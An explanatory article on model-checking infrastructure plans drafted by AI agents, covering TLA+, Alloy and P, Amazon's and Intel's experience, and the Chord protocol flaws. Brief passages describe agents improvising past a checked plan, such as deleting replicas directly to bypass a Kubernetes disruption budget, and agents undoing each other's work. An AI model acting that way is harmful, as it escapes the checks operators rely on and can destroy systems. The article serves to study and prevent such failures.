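# Formally checking AI-generated infrastructure plans before any agent executes them

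## Infrastructure plans, and how a model checker tests one

An infrastructure plan is an ordered or branching set of changes to servers, networks, databases or cloud settings, written down before anyone makes them. Examples include plans to move a database to new machines, upgrade a group of servers without an outage, or delete an unused environment. Until recently, people wrote these plans and carried them out by hand or with scripts. Agents, which are language models that can call tools to act on real systems, now do both.

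Model checking dates from the early 1980s. An engineer writes a simplified formal description of a system, and a program called a model checker explores every state the description allows, within set bounds, to check for broken rules. Chip and protocol designers have relied on it for decades, and Amazon's engineers have applied it to the designs of cloud services since 2011. Applying it to an agent's plan means writing the plan down formally, checking it, and letting the agent act only if the check passes.

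### What a plan looks like

Many plans are still runbooks, lists of instructions in ordinary prose. *Zero downtime deployments* gives a typical one for a service with two instances behind a load balancer (a component that spreads requests over several servers). The operator stops the service on one instance, starts it with the new code, runs a sanity check, tells the load balancer to send requests there, and then repeats these steps for the other instance. If the sanity check fails, the operator stops and leaves the working instance alone. The runbook works only if each instance can handle all the traffic alone, a condition that appears in none of its steps.

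Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, works out most of the plan itself. The engineer writes files that describe the wanted infrastructure (infrastructure as code), and the command `terraform plan` turns them into a list of changes without changing anything in the cloud. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the existing objects to update its records, then compares the configuration with those records and proposes changes that would make the infrastructure match the files. The records are the state file, which maps each entry in the configuration to a real resource, such as a server with a particular ID. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform cannot work without this file. When someone removes a server from the configuration, only the state file still links that server to Terraform and holds the dependencies that determine the order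 of deletion.

The command `terraform apply` carries out the changes, up to ten at a time by default. It normally creates a new plan and prompts for approval before running it. If it is given a saved plan, it runs without a prompt, because Terraform treats passing the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. The `-auto-approve` option skips the prompt for new plans too, even if they delete resources.

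A saved plan can go out of date. The saved file records the lineage and serial number of the state file version the plan was based on. If either differs from the latest version when `apply` runs, Terraform refuses, as the user apparentlymart explained on HashiCorp's forum in reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. Both markers describe Terraform's own records, so a change somebody makes by hand in the cloud provider's console alters neither, and Terraform still accepts the saved plan.

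An agent's plan can also be a plain sequence of tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, writes such a plan as π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is an action from the agent's set of tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an agent that drafts such plans, called AWS DevOps Agent (also sold as AWS Ops Agent). After investigating an incident, it lists specific actions, with a way to validate them and a way to revert them. It also writes instructions that AWS describes as ready for another agent to implement. On August 25, 2026, it gained permission to change live resources, and Takayama soon had it carry out a plan it had drafted, as described in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. Customers see the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps, and AWS says nothing runs until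 they approve it.

That approval is a real safeguard, but the reviewer may find each step sensible and still miss the problem, which often lies in how steps interact with a crash or with someone else's changes. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. Agent A intends to delete it permanently, while agent B intends to delete it and create a new one. If B deletes the machine first, A's deletion fails, and A keeps retrying until it deletes B's replacement. If A deletes it first, B finds the machine gone and creates it again. Either way, one agent undoes the other's work, and timing alone determines which. Terraform orders its own operations using a dependency graph, but that graph doesn't include changes from other workflows.

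Some plans fail because they never finish. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that managed cloud resources by clicking through a web console. After an early wrong step, it often got stuck in a loop of failures.

### States, steps and properties

A model is a simplified formal description of a system or plan as states and steps. Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+* gives the standard account, in which a state is one value for every variable in the model. A step is a pair of consecutive states, and a run (Lamport's word is "behavior") is a sequence of states. The engineer specifies the possible starting states and steps, and every sequence that fits them is a run of the model.

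A specification also states the properties that those runs must satisfy. A safety property states that something bad never happens. The most common kind is an invariant, which must hold in every reachable state, for instance "at least one server answers requests". A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the upgrade finishes". A finite stretch of a run can violate a safety property but never a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later.

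*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines safety and liveness precisely. A run satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite beginning of the run does. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a run that satisfies it. Lamport credits Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider with this definition of liveness and with the theorem that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

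In practice, safety and liveness properties belong together because doing nothing is usually safe. An agent that never starts the upgrade breaks no invariant about availability. A liveness property requires only that the upgrade eventually finish, which may seem too weak to an operator who needs it done by morning. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, answers that a deadline is a safety property, because one can see the moment it passes, and that modelling clocks is rarely worth the effort. Checking liveness is still useful to this operator, since a plan that can never finish will also miss the deadline.

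A plan can fail to finish in two ways. In a deadlock, the system reaches a state from which no step is possible although work remains. In a livelock, steps keep happening but nothing gets done, as with the agent in the web console. Liveness therefore matters even for a plan that is only a finite list of actions, because an action may wait for a condition that never comes true, or retry forever.

Checking liveness also requires a fairness assumption. A model specifies which steps may happen but doesn't require any of them to happen, so without this assumption it includes runs in which everything stops. Weak fairness for a step means that if the step stays possible without interruption, it eventually happens. Strong fairness means that the step eventually happens if it keeps becoming possible, even with interruptions. Lamport's example is a process waiting for a lock that other processes keep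 taking and releasing. Weak fairness allows that process to wait forever, while strong fairness guarantees that it eventually gets the lock. The same applies to an agent that keeps retrying for the lock on a busy Terraform state file.

When a property fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. For a safety property, this is a finite path to a bad state. For a liveness property, it is a path that either halts permanently or enters a loop.

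Several languages and tools recur in this work. TLA+ is Lamport's language for specifying concurrent systems in ordinary mathematics (sets, functions and logic). PlusCal looks more like a simple programming language and translates into TLA+. Most engineers check the result with the model checker TLC. Alloy is a language for specifying relations between objects, and its tool searches all cases up to a small size. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for properties of whole runs, with operators such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Spin and NuSMV are model checkers that accept LTL properties. Spin takes models written in its own language, Promela, in which processes exchange messages. NuSMV represents sets of states as Boolean formulas, so one compact formula can stand for an enormous number of states.

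### Three replicas and one crash

Take a service that runs as three identical copies, or replicas: A, B and C. Each has one of four statuses: old, upgrading, new or crashed. A replica serves requests when it is old or new. At most one replica may crash during the upgrade, and a single bit records whether the crash has happened. All three start out old, and the model has three kinds of step:

- start: an old replica becomes upgrading
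- finish: an upgrading replica becomes new
- crash: if no crash has happened yet, any replica becomes crashed and the bit flips

The invariant is that at least one replica is serving. Suppose an agent, in a hurry, proposes to upgrade two replicas at once: start an upgrade whenever fewer than two are in progress. That leaves one replica serving throughout, and a reviewer could easily nod it through. A model checker returns this:

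| Step | A | B | C | Crash yet? | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | old | old | old | no | 3 |
| A starts | upgrading | old | old | no | 2 |
| B starts | upgrading | upgrading | old | no | 1 |
| C crashes | upgrading | upgrading | crashed | yes | 0 |

No shorter counterexample exists, because each step takes at most one replica out of service. The step that causes the failure is a crash, which isn't part of the agent's plan, so somebody has to add it to the model. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes routinely modelling network and disk errors, crashes and restarts, the loss of a data center, and the actions of human operators. If the engineer leaves out the crash step, the two-at-once plan passes, but only because the model lacks the behaviour that could make it fail.

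A guard on the start step repairs the plan by allowing an upgrade to start only when the other two replicas are up. At most one replica can then be upgrading at any time, because a second upgrade can't start until the first replica is back up. At most one replica can have crashed, so at least one of the three is always up and the invariant holds in every reachable state.

The checker next tests the liveness property, ◇(A, B and C are all new). Even with weak fairness on the start and finish steps, which keeps the plan from stalling for no reason, it finds a failure almost immediately. A crashes in the first step. B and C cannot start because A is down, and A cannot start because it is no longer old. No step remains, so the upgrade is stuck forever with two healthy replicas on the old version. Any plan that cannot restore a crashed replica would violate this property, but the guard makes the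 failure worse by also blocking the healthy replicas.

Something similar happens in real clusters. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines, lets an application's owner set a "disruption budget". Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives an example with three replicas on three machines and a rule that two must stay available. An administrator empties the first machine for a reboot, and its replica restarts elsewhere. The administrator then tries to empty the second, which now holds two replicas. One shuts down, but no machine has room for its replacement, so the budget forbids moving the other. The budget is working as intended, but the operation blocks until the administrator adds a machine.

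In the small model, the fix is to add a repair step that makes a crashed replica old again, and to put weak fairness on that step too. Without weak fairness on repair, TLC would report a run in which A crashes and is never repaired, although repair is possible. With it, the property passes. After the one crash, repair stays possible until it happens, so weak fairness guarantees it. From then on, all the replicas are healthy or upgrading, each upgrade that has started finishes, and each old replica gets its turn.

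That pass depends on two assumptions that the plan cannot guarantee. The first is that a person or program will repair crashed replicas, which depends on the organisation and its on-call rota. The second is that there will be at most one crash. If each repair made another crash possible, A could be upgrading while B crashes, and B could come back on the old version just as A finishes. Then B could be upgrading while C crashes, and so on round the circle, so one replica would always be behind. Even strong fairness does not exclude that run, since every start, finish and repair in it happens infinitely often.

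### Exhaustive search and its limit

Three replicas with four statuses each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the crash bit doubles them to 128. The final version of the plan reaches half of these: 20 states before the crash, 24 while a replica is down, and 20 after the repair. TLC starts from the initial state and works out every possible next state, then every next state of those, skipping any it has already visited. When it finds no new states, it has covered every run of the model, including the endless ones.

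Skipping known states saves a model checker a lot of work. Terraform may have ten operations under way at once, which can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, and a test exercises one order each time. But if all that matters is which operations are done, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a model checker can get through those quickly. *Modeling Zero-Downtime Deployments with TLA+* gives the example of three servers that each take two steps to update. In theory there are up to 90 runs and 1,170 steps to check, but the model checker only has to check about ten steps, because most of them lead to states it has already seen.

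This kind of coverage ignores likelihood. TLA+ can express that every run ends well, but not that 99% of them do. A run with a crash at the worst possible moment counts the same as an uneventful one, which helps in finding rare disasters but not in deciding whether preventing them is worth the cost.

The search becomes impractical as models grow. Each additional replica multiplies the number of combinations by four, so ten replicas have about two million and twenty have over two trillion. Engineers call this state explosion. In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) calls it the number one problem in formal verification. He contrasts the 1,024 states of ten bits with the roughly 2 to the power of 512,000 states of a single processor core's innermost cache, which holds 64 kilobytes. Symbolic methods like NuSMV's can handle much larger models, but they still have a limit. Engineers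 mostly cope by keeping models small, for example by modeling three replicas instead of three hundred. They rely on the fact that a design error usually shows up in a small case. But a check with three replicas will pass a plan that fails only when the fortieth server exhausts a quota.

### Three questions about any pass

When a plan passes a model checker, the proof applies only to the model, and the real infrastructure can still go wrong. Dantas and colleagues see the whole process as fragile because the specification may not mean what its writer intended, the verification may use an inaccurate model, and enforcement may block single bad actions while the task as a whole stays unsafe. Each stage suggests a question to ask about any attempt to check a plan.

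Lamport says no model describes a real system with complete accuracy, so the question is whether the omissions matter. The crash step was one detail that mattered. In the case Li and colleagues describe, a model of agent A alone would pass because it would leave out agent B. Fidelity, the degree to which a model reflects what the plan or system really does, is also hard to judge from the checker's report, since "no error" looks the same for a faithful model and an empty one.

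A plan can pass a model checker and still be wrong if the properties being checked leave out something that matters. The design in *Modeling Zero-Downtime Deployments with TLA+* first passes with a single invariant, that all servers open to customers run the same version, although no property yet covers downtime. Once an invariant for downtime is added, the checker finds a run in which the only server left in the load balancer is itself updating. After that is fixed, both invariants hold, but the finished deployment still leaves one server out of the load balancer permanently, and it takes a third property to expose this. Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, are the most likely to be omitted. According to Lamport, engineers often don't bother with fairness conditions, because errors in which a system does something wrong are more numerous and harder to find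 than errors in which it fails to act. Omitting them may be reasonable for a protocol designer, but it is riskier for an agent that can wait or retry all night.

Execution may not follow the plan that was checked. If a team reviews a Terraform plan without saving it, a later `apply` computes a new plan, which can differ if anything has changed in the meantime. Saving the plan prevents this, but people can still make changes by hand outside Terraform. Agents can also depart from the plan by improvising when they encounter an error. For example, Kubernetes enforces its disruption budget only on requests that go through its eviction interface, so deleting a replica directly bypasses the budget. If a checked plan correctly waits for a blocked machine to empty, an agent can delete the remaining replicas instead, and neither the proof nor the budget will prevent this.

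## Amazon: TLA+ on the designs of cloud services

Amazon Web Services offers the fullest early record of model checking on cloud systems. Its engineers began using TLA+ in 2011, and six of them described the results in 2014 and in a revised version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). By then seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. They checked the designs of services that run for years, whereas an infrastructure plan may run only once, but several of those designs do what infrastructure plans do, such as moving data between machines while customers keep using the service.

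### From one engineer to seven teams

Chris Newcombe started the effort because systems he had designed and reviewed kept having bugs, even though Amazon considered them successful. Those systems already had safeguards that detected errors in production and limited the damage. But they could not recover customer data that a bug had destroyed, so he looked for a way to prevent such bugs at the design stage. Like most engineers, he had assumed that formal methods worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind after learning that Pamela Zave had found serious bugs with Alloy, but he chose TLA+ because Alloy was too limited for some of Amazon's data structures. His colleagues had no time to learn either language until a project needed one.

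That project was DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon launched in January 2012. It keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers and offers reads that are guaranteed to return the latest write. Tim Rath, who designed the replication, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The system had also run for long periods under heavy load on real hardware, and Rath had written detailed informal proofs, which caught several bugs in early versions of the design. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks, and TLC checked it on a cluster of ten machines with eight cores each. A small, complicated part of the algorithm passed, but in the broader algorithm TLC found a bug that could lose data.

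Newcombe and colleagues don't publish the counterexample, but they describe its general form. The data loss requires a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other processing. The shortest run that produces it has 35 steps, whereas the two-at-once upgrade in the three-replica example fails after three steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. In a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, James Hamilton's blog post about DynamoDB, Rath later wrote that his bugs were clear from TLC's traces and easy to fix, but that no amount of thinking would have led him to them.

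He added that bugs like these could stay hidden for years in a smaller system and show up within months or days in a very large one. Amazon's storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013. At that rate, an error that happens once in a billion requests would happen about every fifteen minutes.

After the DynamoDB work, Newcombe presented TLA+ to other engineers under the title "Debugging Designs". The early users called TLA+ "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" because they thought those words would put people off. A team working on S3 asked for help immediately.

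One S3 algorithm had a known bug that several design and code reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC found that the same problem could still occur in a different way. The team proposed a stronger fix, which passed. This may be the paper's most useful example for anyone reviewing an agent's plan, because the reviewers knew what the problem was and still approved a fix that didn't work.

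Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) list six specifications, covering four of the ten systems. The line counts exclude comments.

| System | Design | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
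| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939, TLA+ | 3 bugs, with counterexamples of up to 35 steps |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223, PlusCal | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318, TLA+ | 1 bug, and confirmation that an aggressive optimisation was safe |

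That makes ten bugs in about 3,000 lines, not counting those in later fixes and optimisations. The shortest specification revealed as many bugs as the longest. This is encouraging for infrastructure plans, since few teams would write 900 lines of TLA+ to check one upgrade, but 100 lines seems possible.

### How the engineers work

Engineers usually design the normal case first and then ask what might go wrong. They stop well before the rarest combinations of events, because there are too many to imagine. With TLA+, Amazon's engineers start by writing down what has to go right. This includes safety properties, such as that committed data is always present and correct, and liveness properties, such as that every request eventually gets a response. Next they write down what the design assumes about its surroundings, such as that a process which hasn't restarted still remembers its state. Then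 they add the failures as steps, and TLC combines them. Writing down the assumptions would have exposed the unstated condition in the two-instance runbook.

Amazon's engineers model a system's design but not its code. A team writes an ordinary prose document, then translates parts of it into PlusCal or TLA+, keeping the result to a few hundred lines. New users always ask how the engineers know that the code implements the checked design, and they answer that they don't. They argue that checking the design is still worthwhile because code that correctly implements a flawed design is still wrong, and because finding a strong invariant gives programmers something to check in the running program.

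TLC also needs a finite model, so engineers check small instances. Batson and Lamport (2003) explain in *High-Level Specifications* that the specification can allow any number of processors and queues of any length, while a separate configuration file sets the number of processors to, say, three and caps the length of the queues. The engineer then raises these limits until they are confident in the design or the run takes too long. Rath's confidence in DynamoDB also depends on his judgement that the instance he checked was large enough.

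Much of the benefit of a specification comes later, when engineers want to change the system. When Rath designed a feature for migrating DynamoDB data between data centers, he could add it quickly because he already had a specification. TLC found that his first design would have introduced a subtle bug. Other engineers used their specifications to test optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky, such as removing locks or relaxing the constraints on message order. More recently, Amazon modelled a commit protocol for the Aurora database and found how to reduce a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5.

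The migration feature is the closest of these examples to checking an infrastructure plan. It suggests that if a team keeps a model of its cluster, checking each plan an agent proposes requires only a small addition to that model. For a one-off plan on a system that nobody has modelled, the team has to write the whole specification. At Amazon, a first specification took about two weeks, including the time to learn the language.

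### A missed bug and a slow collapse

The lock manager's data structure had a liveness bug, which the engineers missed because they hadn't checked liveness. A decade earlier, Batson and Lamport had written that engineers usually don't even write a liveness property, and that checking one is inherently much harder than checking a safety property, so it is feasible only for extremely small models of real systems. Computers have become faster since 2003, and a plan for a few servers makes a far smaller model than a processor's memory system, so this difficulty is a weaker reason to skip checking liveness in an infrastructure plan.

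Newcombe and colleagues also describe a kind of failure they could not usefully model, in which a system becomes too slow for customers to use although no step in its logic is wrong. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 800, and clients try each request up to three times. If a brief pause makes every request time out, the server may receive 2,400 attempts a second. It spends much of its time on requests clients have already given up on, and it stays overloaded after the pause ends. If clients keep trying each request three times, the server can't catch up until demand falls to about 333 requests a second.

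Such a system still answers requests, so it is neither deadlocked nor livelocked, and the property "every request eventually gets a response" may well hold. An engineer could add a deadline for responses, but ordinary disks, networks and operating systems can't guarantee that it will be met, and Amazon accepts very short slowdowns.

Researchers now call these metastable failures. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, count them among the most important causes of unavailability in the cloud. AWS studies them with simulations that assign probabilities and delays to events, sometimes reusing existing TLA+ models, but Brooker and Desai consider the tools immature and the modelling laborious. One trigger they mention is an emptied cache, so an agent's plan to replace a group of cache servers could satisfy every safety and liveness property and still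 bring the service down.

### Why many teams moved to P

In the early reports, engineers from entry level to principal got useful results from TLA+ after two to three weeks, some studying on their own in the evenings and at weekends. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai reported that as TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn it and become productive. They think this is because it looks more like mathematics than a programming language.

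Amazon's engineers turned to P, a programming language for modelling a system as state machines that send each other messages. Microsoft's engineers first used it on the USB drivers for Windows 8, and AWS has developed it since 2019. Most of Amazon's developers build services that exchange messages, so the approach is familiar to them. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always reflects the latest completed write, which S3 had not guaranteed before December 2020. P helped the team remove several design bugs early on.

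A smaller project resembles an infrastructure plan more closely. P's *Case Studies* describes a model of the protocol for remotely updating small internet-connected devices. A device learns of an update, downloads it, checks its signature and installs it. Modelling the protocol revealed three bugs that pointed to possible problems in the real software.

*Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* (Desai, Brooker and colleagues, 2023) also reports that engineers eliminated a large fraction of bugs by writing the specification, before any checker ran. If that holds for agents' plans too, a team that has a language model generate the specification and looks only at the checker's verdict might lose that part of the benefit, because nobody has thought the plan through.

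A team can also use P as a gate by setting its release process to stop when a P check fails. But a pass from P may mean less than one from TLC, because P's default checker, unlike TLC, can repeat executions and doesn't guarantee to cover them all. P's developers added another checker, PSym, that never repeats an execution, but they recommend starting it on tests with few replicas because exhaustive exploration is generally impossible for large models. Anyone who uses P to approve an agent's plan should therefore ask which checker ran and how much it covered.

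AWS also uses several techniques that run the real software, which helps with the gap between design and code:

- In deterministic simulation, the system runs inside a single-threaded simulator that controls timing, message order and other sources of randomness. Developers can replay an awkward sequence of events exactly.
- Fuzzing feeds a system large amounts of random input. When Amazon built a version of Aurora that splits data over many machines, engineers generated random databases and queries and compared the answers with those of the version that doesn't split it.
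- Fault injection deliberately causes failures in a test system or a live one. Amazon's retail site ran 733 such experiments to prepare for its Prime Day sale in 2024.
- PObserve, which the P team built in 2023, compares a system's logs with its P specification, in testing or in production.

PObserve addresses the question that new TLA+ users always ask, at least for the runs that appear in the logs. But it checks those logs after the fact, so by the time it showed that an agent had departed from a checked plan, the agent might already have deleted the database. Preventing that requires a runtime monitor, which checks each action as the agent attempts it and can block it.

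Amazon still uses TLA+, alongside the P language. In *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, Brooker (2024) lists Aurora, DynamoDB, Lambda and EBS among the services that still rely on TLA+. He also quotes an earlier paper of his in which the team found TLA+ perhaps most useful as precise documentation of its protocols, ahead of model checking. He writes in his slides that he doesn't know how to reach ordinary working engineers.

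### How strong is the evidence?

Almost everything known about TLA+ at Amazon comes from people who used it there and wanted colleagues to use it too. They had no control group, such as similar teams that spent the same weeks on more testing. They published neither the specifications nor a count of the bugs later found in designs that had passed. They also chose which systems to check and which to put in the table. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* notes that companies usually don't discuss their engineering process and that their specifications are almost always proprietary. A team that tried TLA+ for a month and gave up would probably not appear in any published account.

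The learning times are especially vulnerable to survivorship bias. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, found more than 100 TLA+ models in Amazon's code and described engineers who taught themselves in less than a week. They add the question "survival bias?" on their slide, which is fair because engineers who gave up would have left no model to count. They also called the use of TLA+ sporadic and ad hoc, whereas the 2015 article called formal methods routine at Amazon. Two to three weeks is therefore best read as the time motivated engineers needed when they had a hard problem to solve.

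The bugs are better evidence. At DynamoDB, TLC found a bug that could lose data in a design that had already been through reviews, fault injection, stress tests and informal proofs. This is only a partial comparison, because nobody measured what those other methods would have caught after TLC. The claim that no other technique would have found such bugs is harder to accept in general, because testing did find Munteanu's bug after several months.

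Michael Deardeuff and Newcombe happened to specify the same new algorithm independently, in quite different styles, and both specifications exposed the same critical bug. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a useful model doesn't depend entirely on who writes it. These specifications don't cover the parts of a service that nobody modelled, and DynamoDB had a major outage in October 2025 that began in the automation around the database.

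Intel's record is older and more informative about how long the work takes. Lamport's *TLA+ Use at Intel* reproduces an account from around 2002 by Brannon Batson, then an engineer there. The engineers were designing a cache-coherence protocol, which keeps the copies of data held by different processors consistent. They spent about two months at a whiteboard, two more writing the specification, and five weeks running TLC and fixing the errors it found. A recent graduate, who learned TLA+ within weeks, later took a significant optimisation through the whole cycle in six weeks.

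TLC can report how many times each kind of step occurred during a check. When one never occurred, the engineers either changed the model until it did or convinced themselves that it never could. Anyone checking an agent's plan could take the same precaution against a vacuous pass, in which a plan passes because the model never reaches the behaviour that could break it. If a mistake had disabled the crash step in the three-replica example, TLC would report zero crashes.

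Intel did report what the method had missed on a later processor. By 2008 its verification team had filed 45 issues that needed special attention, and a lead designer credited the team with finding hundreds of bugs before engineers wrote the detailed code for the chip. The manufactured chip had shown no bugs in the coherence protocol, but it did contain one bug in the areas the team had checked, in the processor's detailed design. Intel traced it to a false claim that the logic in question would never interact with certain protocols. The team had accepted the claim without good grounds.

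## Alloy: the Chord protocol and exhaustive search of small cases

The study that changed Newcombe's mind about formal methods used Alloy. TLC follows a system step by step from an initial state, whereas Alloy suits questions about whether any arrangement of objects can obey all the stated rules and still break a property. Many infrastructure questions take this form, such as whether a new set of firewall rules leaves a route from the internet to a database.

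### How the Alloy Analyzer searches

In Alloy everything is a relation, which is essentially a table of linked objects. A signature declares a set of objects, and its fields link them to other objects. A fact is a rule that always holds, and an assertion is a claim that should follow from the facts. This is a small model of some firewall rules that an agent might propose:

```
sig Machine { opens: set Machine }
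one sig Gateway, Database extends Machine {}
fact NoDirectAccess { Database not in Gateway.opens }
assert Isolated { Database not in Gateway.^opens }
check Isolated for 3
```

The field `opens` lists the machines that each machine may connect to. The fact rules out a direct connection from the gateway to the database. The assertion is stronger because `^` means "in one or more hops", so it also covers indirect routes. The last line makes the Alloy Analyzer, the language's tool, look for a counterexample with at most three machines. This limit is called the scope.

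The Analyzer finds a counterexample in which the gateway connects to a third machine, which connects to the database. To get there, it translates the model into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Each possible connection becomes one variable, so three machines give nine. The formula combines the facts with the opposite of the assertion. If GD means "the gateway may connect to the database" and M is the third machine, the part that matters is

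¬GD ∧ (GD ∨ (GM ∧ MD))

The only solution makes GD false and both GM and MD true, which is the indirect route.

Larger models have too many combinations to try one by one. One relation over five objects has 25 possible links, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible values. Five such relations have about 4 × 10³⁷ combinations. Programs called SAT solvers usually find the answer after examining a tiny part of that space, because they can rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

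If two facts in an Alloy model contradict each other, no arrangement satisfies both, so every assertion passes vacuously. The `run` command helps to catch this mistake because it looks for an example that satisfies the facts and, in this case, finds none.

### The small-scope hypothesis

The firewall rules pass with a scope of two because the model has no third machine to connect through. *Introduction to Lightweight Formal Methods* explains that a pass guarantees only that no counterexample exists within the scope, and that any broader claim needs a separate argument. The usual argument is the small-scope hypothesis, that most design errors show up in some small instance. This hypothesis is a generalisation from experience and isn't guaranteed to hold for a particular model.

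Some of the evidence comes from Alloy users who repeated their checks at several scopes and found that a small one would have caught every bug they knew about. This is a little circular, since they couldn't count bugs that appear only at sizes they didn't try. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, used thousands of wrong specifications that students had written for four teaching exercises. For most requirements, a handful of examples, usually two valid and two invalid with at most three objects of each type, exposed every wrong attempt. But these were students' mistakes in simple exercises.

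The hypothesis fails when an error appears only with more objects than the scope allows. If the firewall rules banned every route of up to three hops, the smallest counterexample would need five machines. The Analyzer's default scope is three, so an engineer who didn't change it would see the check pass.

### What Zave found in Chord

Chord, published in 2001, is a protocol that lets many machines share stored data without a central coordinator. Each machine has a numerical identifier and keeps a pointer to its successor, the machine with the next identifier, so that the machines form a ring. Each machine also keeps a short list of further successors in case the first one fails. Machines can join, leave or crash at any time, and the others repair their pointers by regularly querying their neighbours. The protocol is correct if it has the liveness property that, once machines stop joining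 and failing, every member can eventually reach every other.

The original Chord paper, for several years the fourth-most-cited paper in computer science, listed "provable correctness" among the protocol's distinguishing features. A companion paper listed invariants of the protocol. *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (Zave, 2010) pointed out that the only "proof" covered machines joining and the ring repairing itself, with no failures. With the Analyzer's help, Zave proved that this part of the protocol is correct. The problems came from failures, as in the three-replica upgrade.

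Zave's *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012) describes an Alloy model of the full protocol in about 100 lines. Zave restated the claimed invariants as seven precise properties, and the 2001 version of Chord violated all of them. The protocol eventually repairs violations of three of them, although lookups may fail in the meantime. Violations of the other four are permanent and cut some members off from others for good:

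| Property | How it fails |
|---|---|
| There is a ring | A member adopts a successor that has already failed |
| There is only one ring | A ring of two splits after two joins and two failures |
| The ring is in identifier order | A ring of three ends up in the wrong order after three joins and three failures |
| Members outside the ring stay connected to it | A newcomer's only pointer leads to a failed member |

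The split needs only two original members, 25 and 60, with two successor pointers each. In a ring of two, each member's second successor is itself. Machines 31 and 19 then join, so 25 points first to 31 and 60 points first to 19, but the old members haven't yet updated their second pointers. Both newcomers crash. Member 25 falls back on its second pointer and finds itself, and so does 60. Each is now a ring of one, and the protocol has no way to reunite them.

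These counterexamples involve few machines but many steps. A typical one takes 20 events, and the Analyzer could only search runs of fewer than five. Zave therefore worked backward by hand from each violation to a legal starting state, then used the Analyzer to confirm that every event was allowed. A check of an agent's plan is also limited in how many machines and how many steps it covers. Three servers may be enough to reveal an error, but a search that stops at ten steps will miss it if it takes 20 to appear.

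Critics replied that the flaws were either obvious, and so fixed by every implementer, or too unlikely to matter. In *How to Make Chord Correct*, Zave (2015) answered that some implementations kept the flaws, and that nobody could estimate the probabilities without knowing each implementation's timing. David Wetherall, whose public review accompanied the 2012 paper, was unsure whether the errors mattered much in practice, because working systems have to survive worse faults and may have their own ways to repair a broken ring. Zave's study showed that the published design was wrong, but it didn't measure how often real rings broke.

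### The repair

The Analyzer couldn't check long runs, so Zave needed an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. With such an invariant, checking single steps is enough to cover runs of any length. Finding one was the hard part, because several obvious candidates permitted states from which one more step broke the ring.

The 2015 repair worked only if a few members never left the network. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) removed that condition. In the repaired protocol, members keep their successor lists full and check that a machine is alive before storing a pointer to it. The network also starts with at least r + 1 members instead of one, where r is the length of each successor list. These changes don't make Chord significantly slower.

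The invariant requires every member to have at least one live successor in its list, and at least r + 1 members to be "principal", meaning that no member's list skips over them. For example, if member 27's list is 29, 34, it skips member 30, so 30 isn't principal. A typical network has r between 2 and 5, so three to six principal members can protect a network of millions. *It Takes a Village* (2025), which looks back at the Chord case, remarks that the claimed properties look nothing like this invariant. Someone reviewing a plan could easily write down seven sensible properties and still miss the one that explains why the plan works.

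Zave proved the repaired protocol correct by hand for networks of any size, and used the Analyzer to guard against mistakes in the proof. Those checks covered values of r up to 3 and networks of up to nine nodes. While the model was still a draft, raising the number of nodes from five to six exposed many new counterexamples, but going to seven or more never exposed another. This is good evidence for the small-scope hypothesis, though a team that had stopped at five nodes would have approved faulty drafts.

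### Time, liveness and the choice between Alloy and TLA+

Zave had to model time by hand, attaching a moment to every pointer. Alloy 6 makes time part of the language. The modeller uses the keyword `var` to mark anything that can change and states properties in LTL, so the Analyzer can search directly for counterexamples to liveness properties. The modeller still has to write the fairness assumptions.

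*Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026) notes that a bounded search of this kind limits both the number of objects and the length of the run. Alloy 6 can also pass a model to NuSMV, which removes the limit on length but not the limit on the number of objects.

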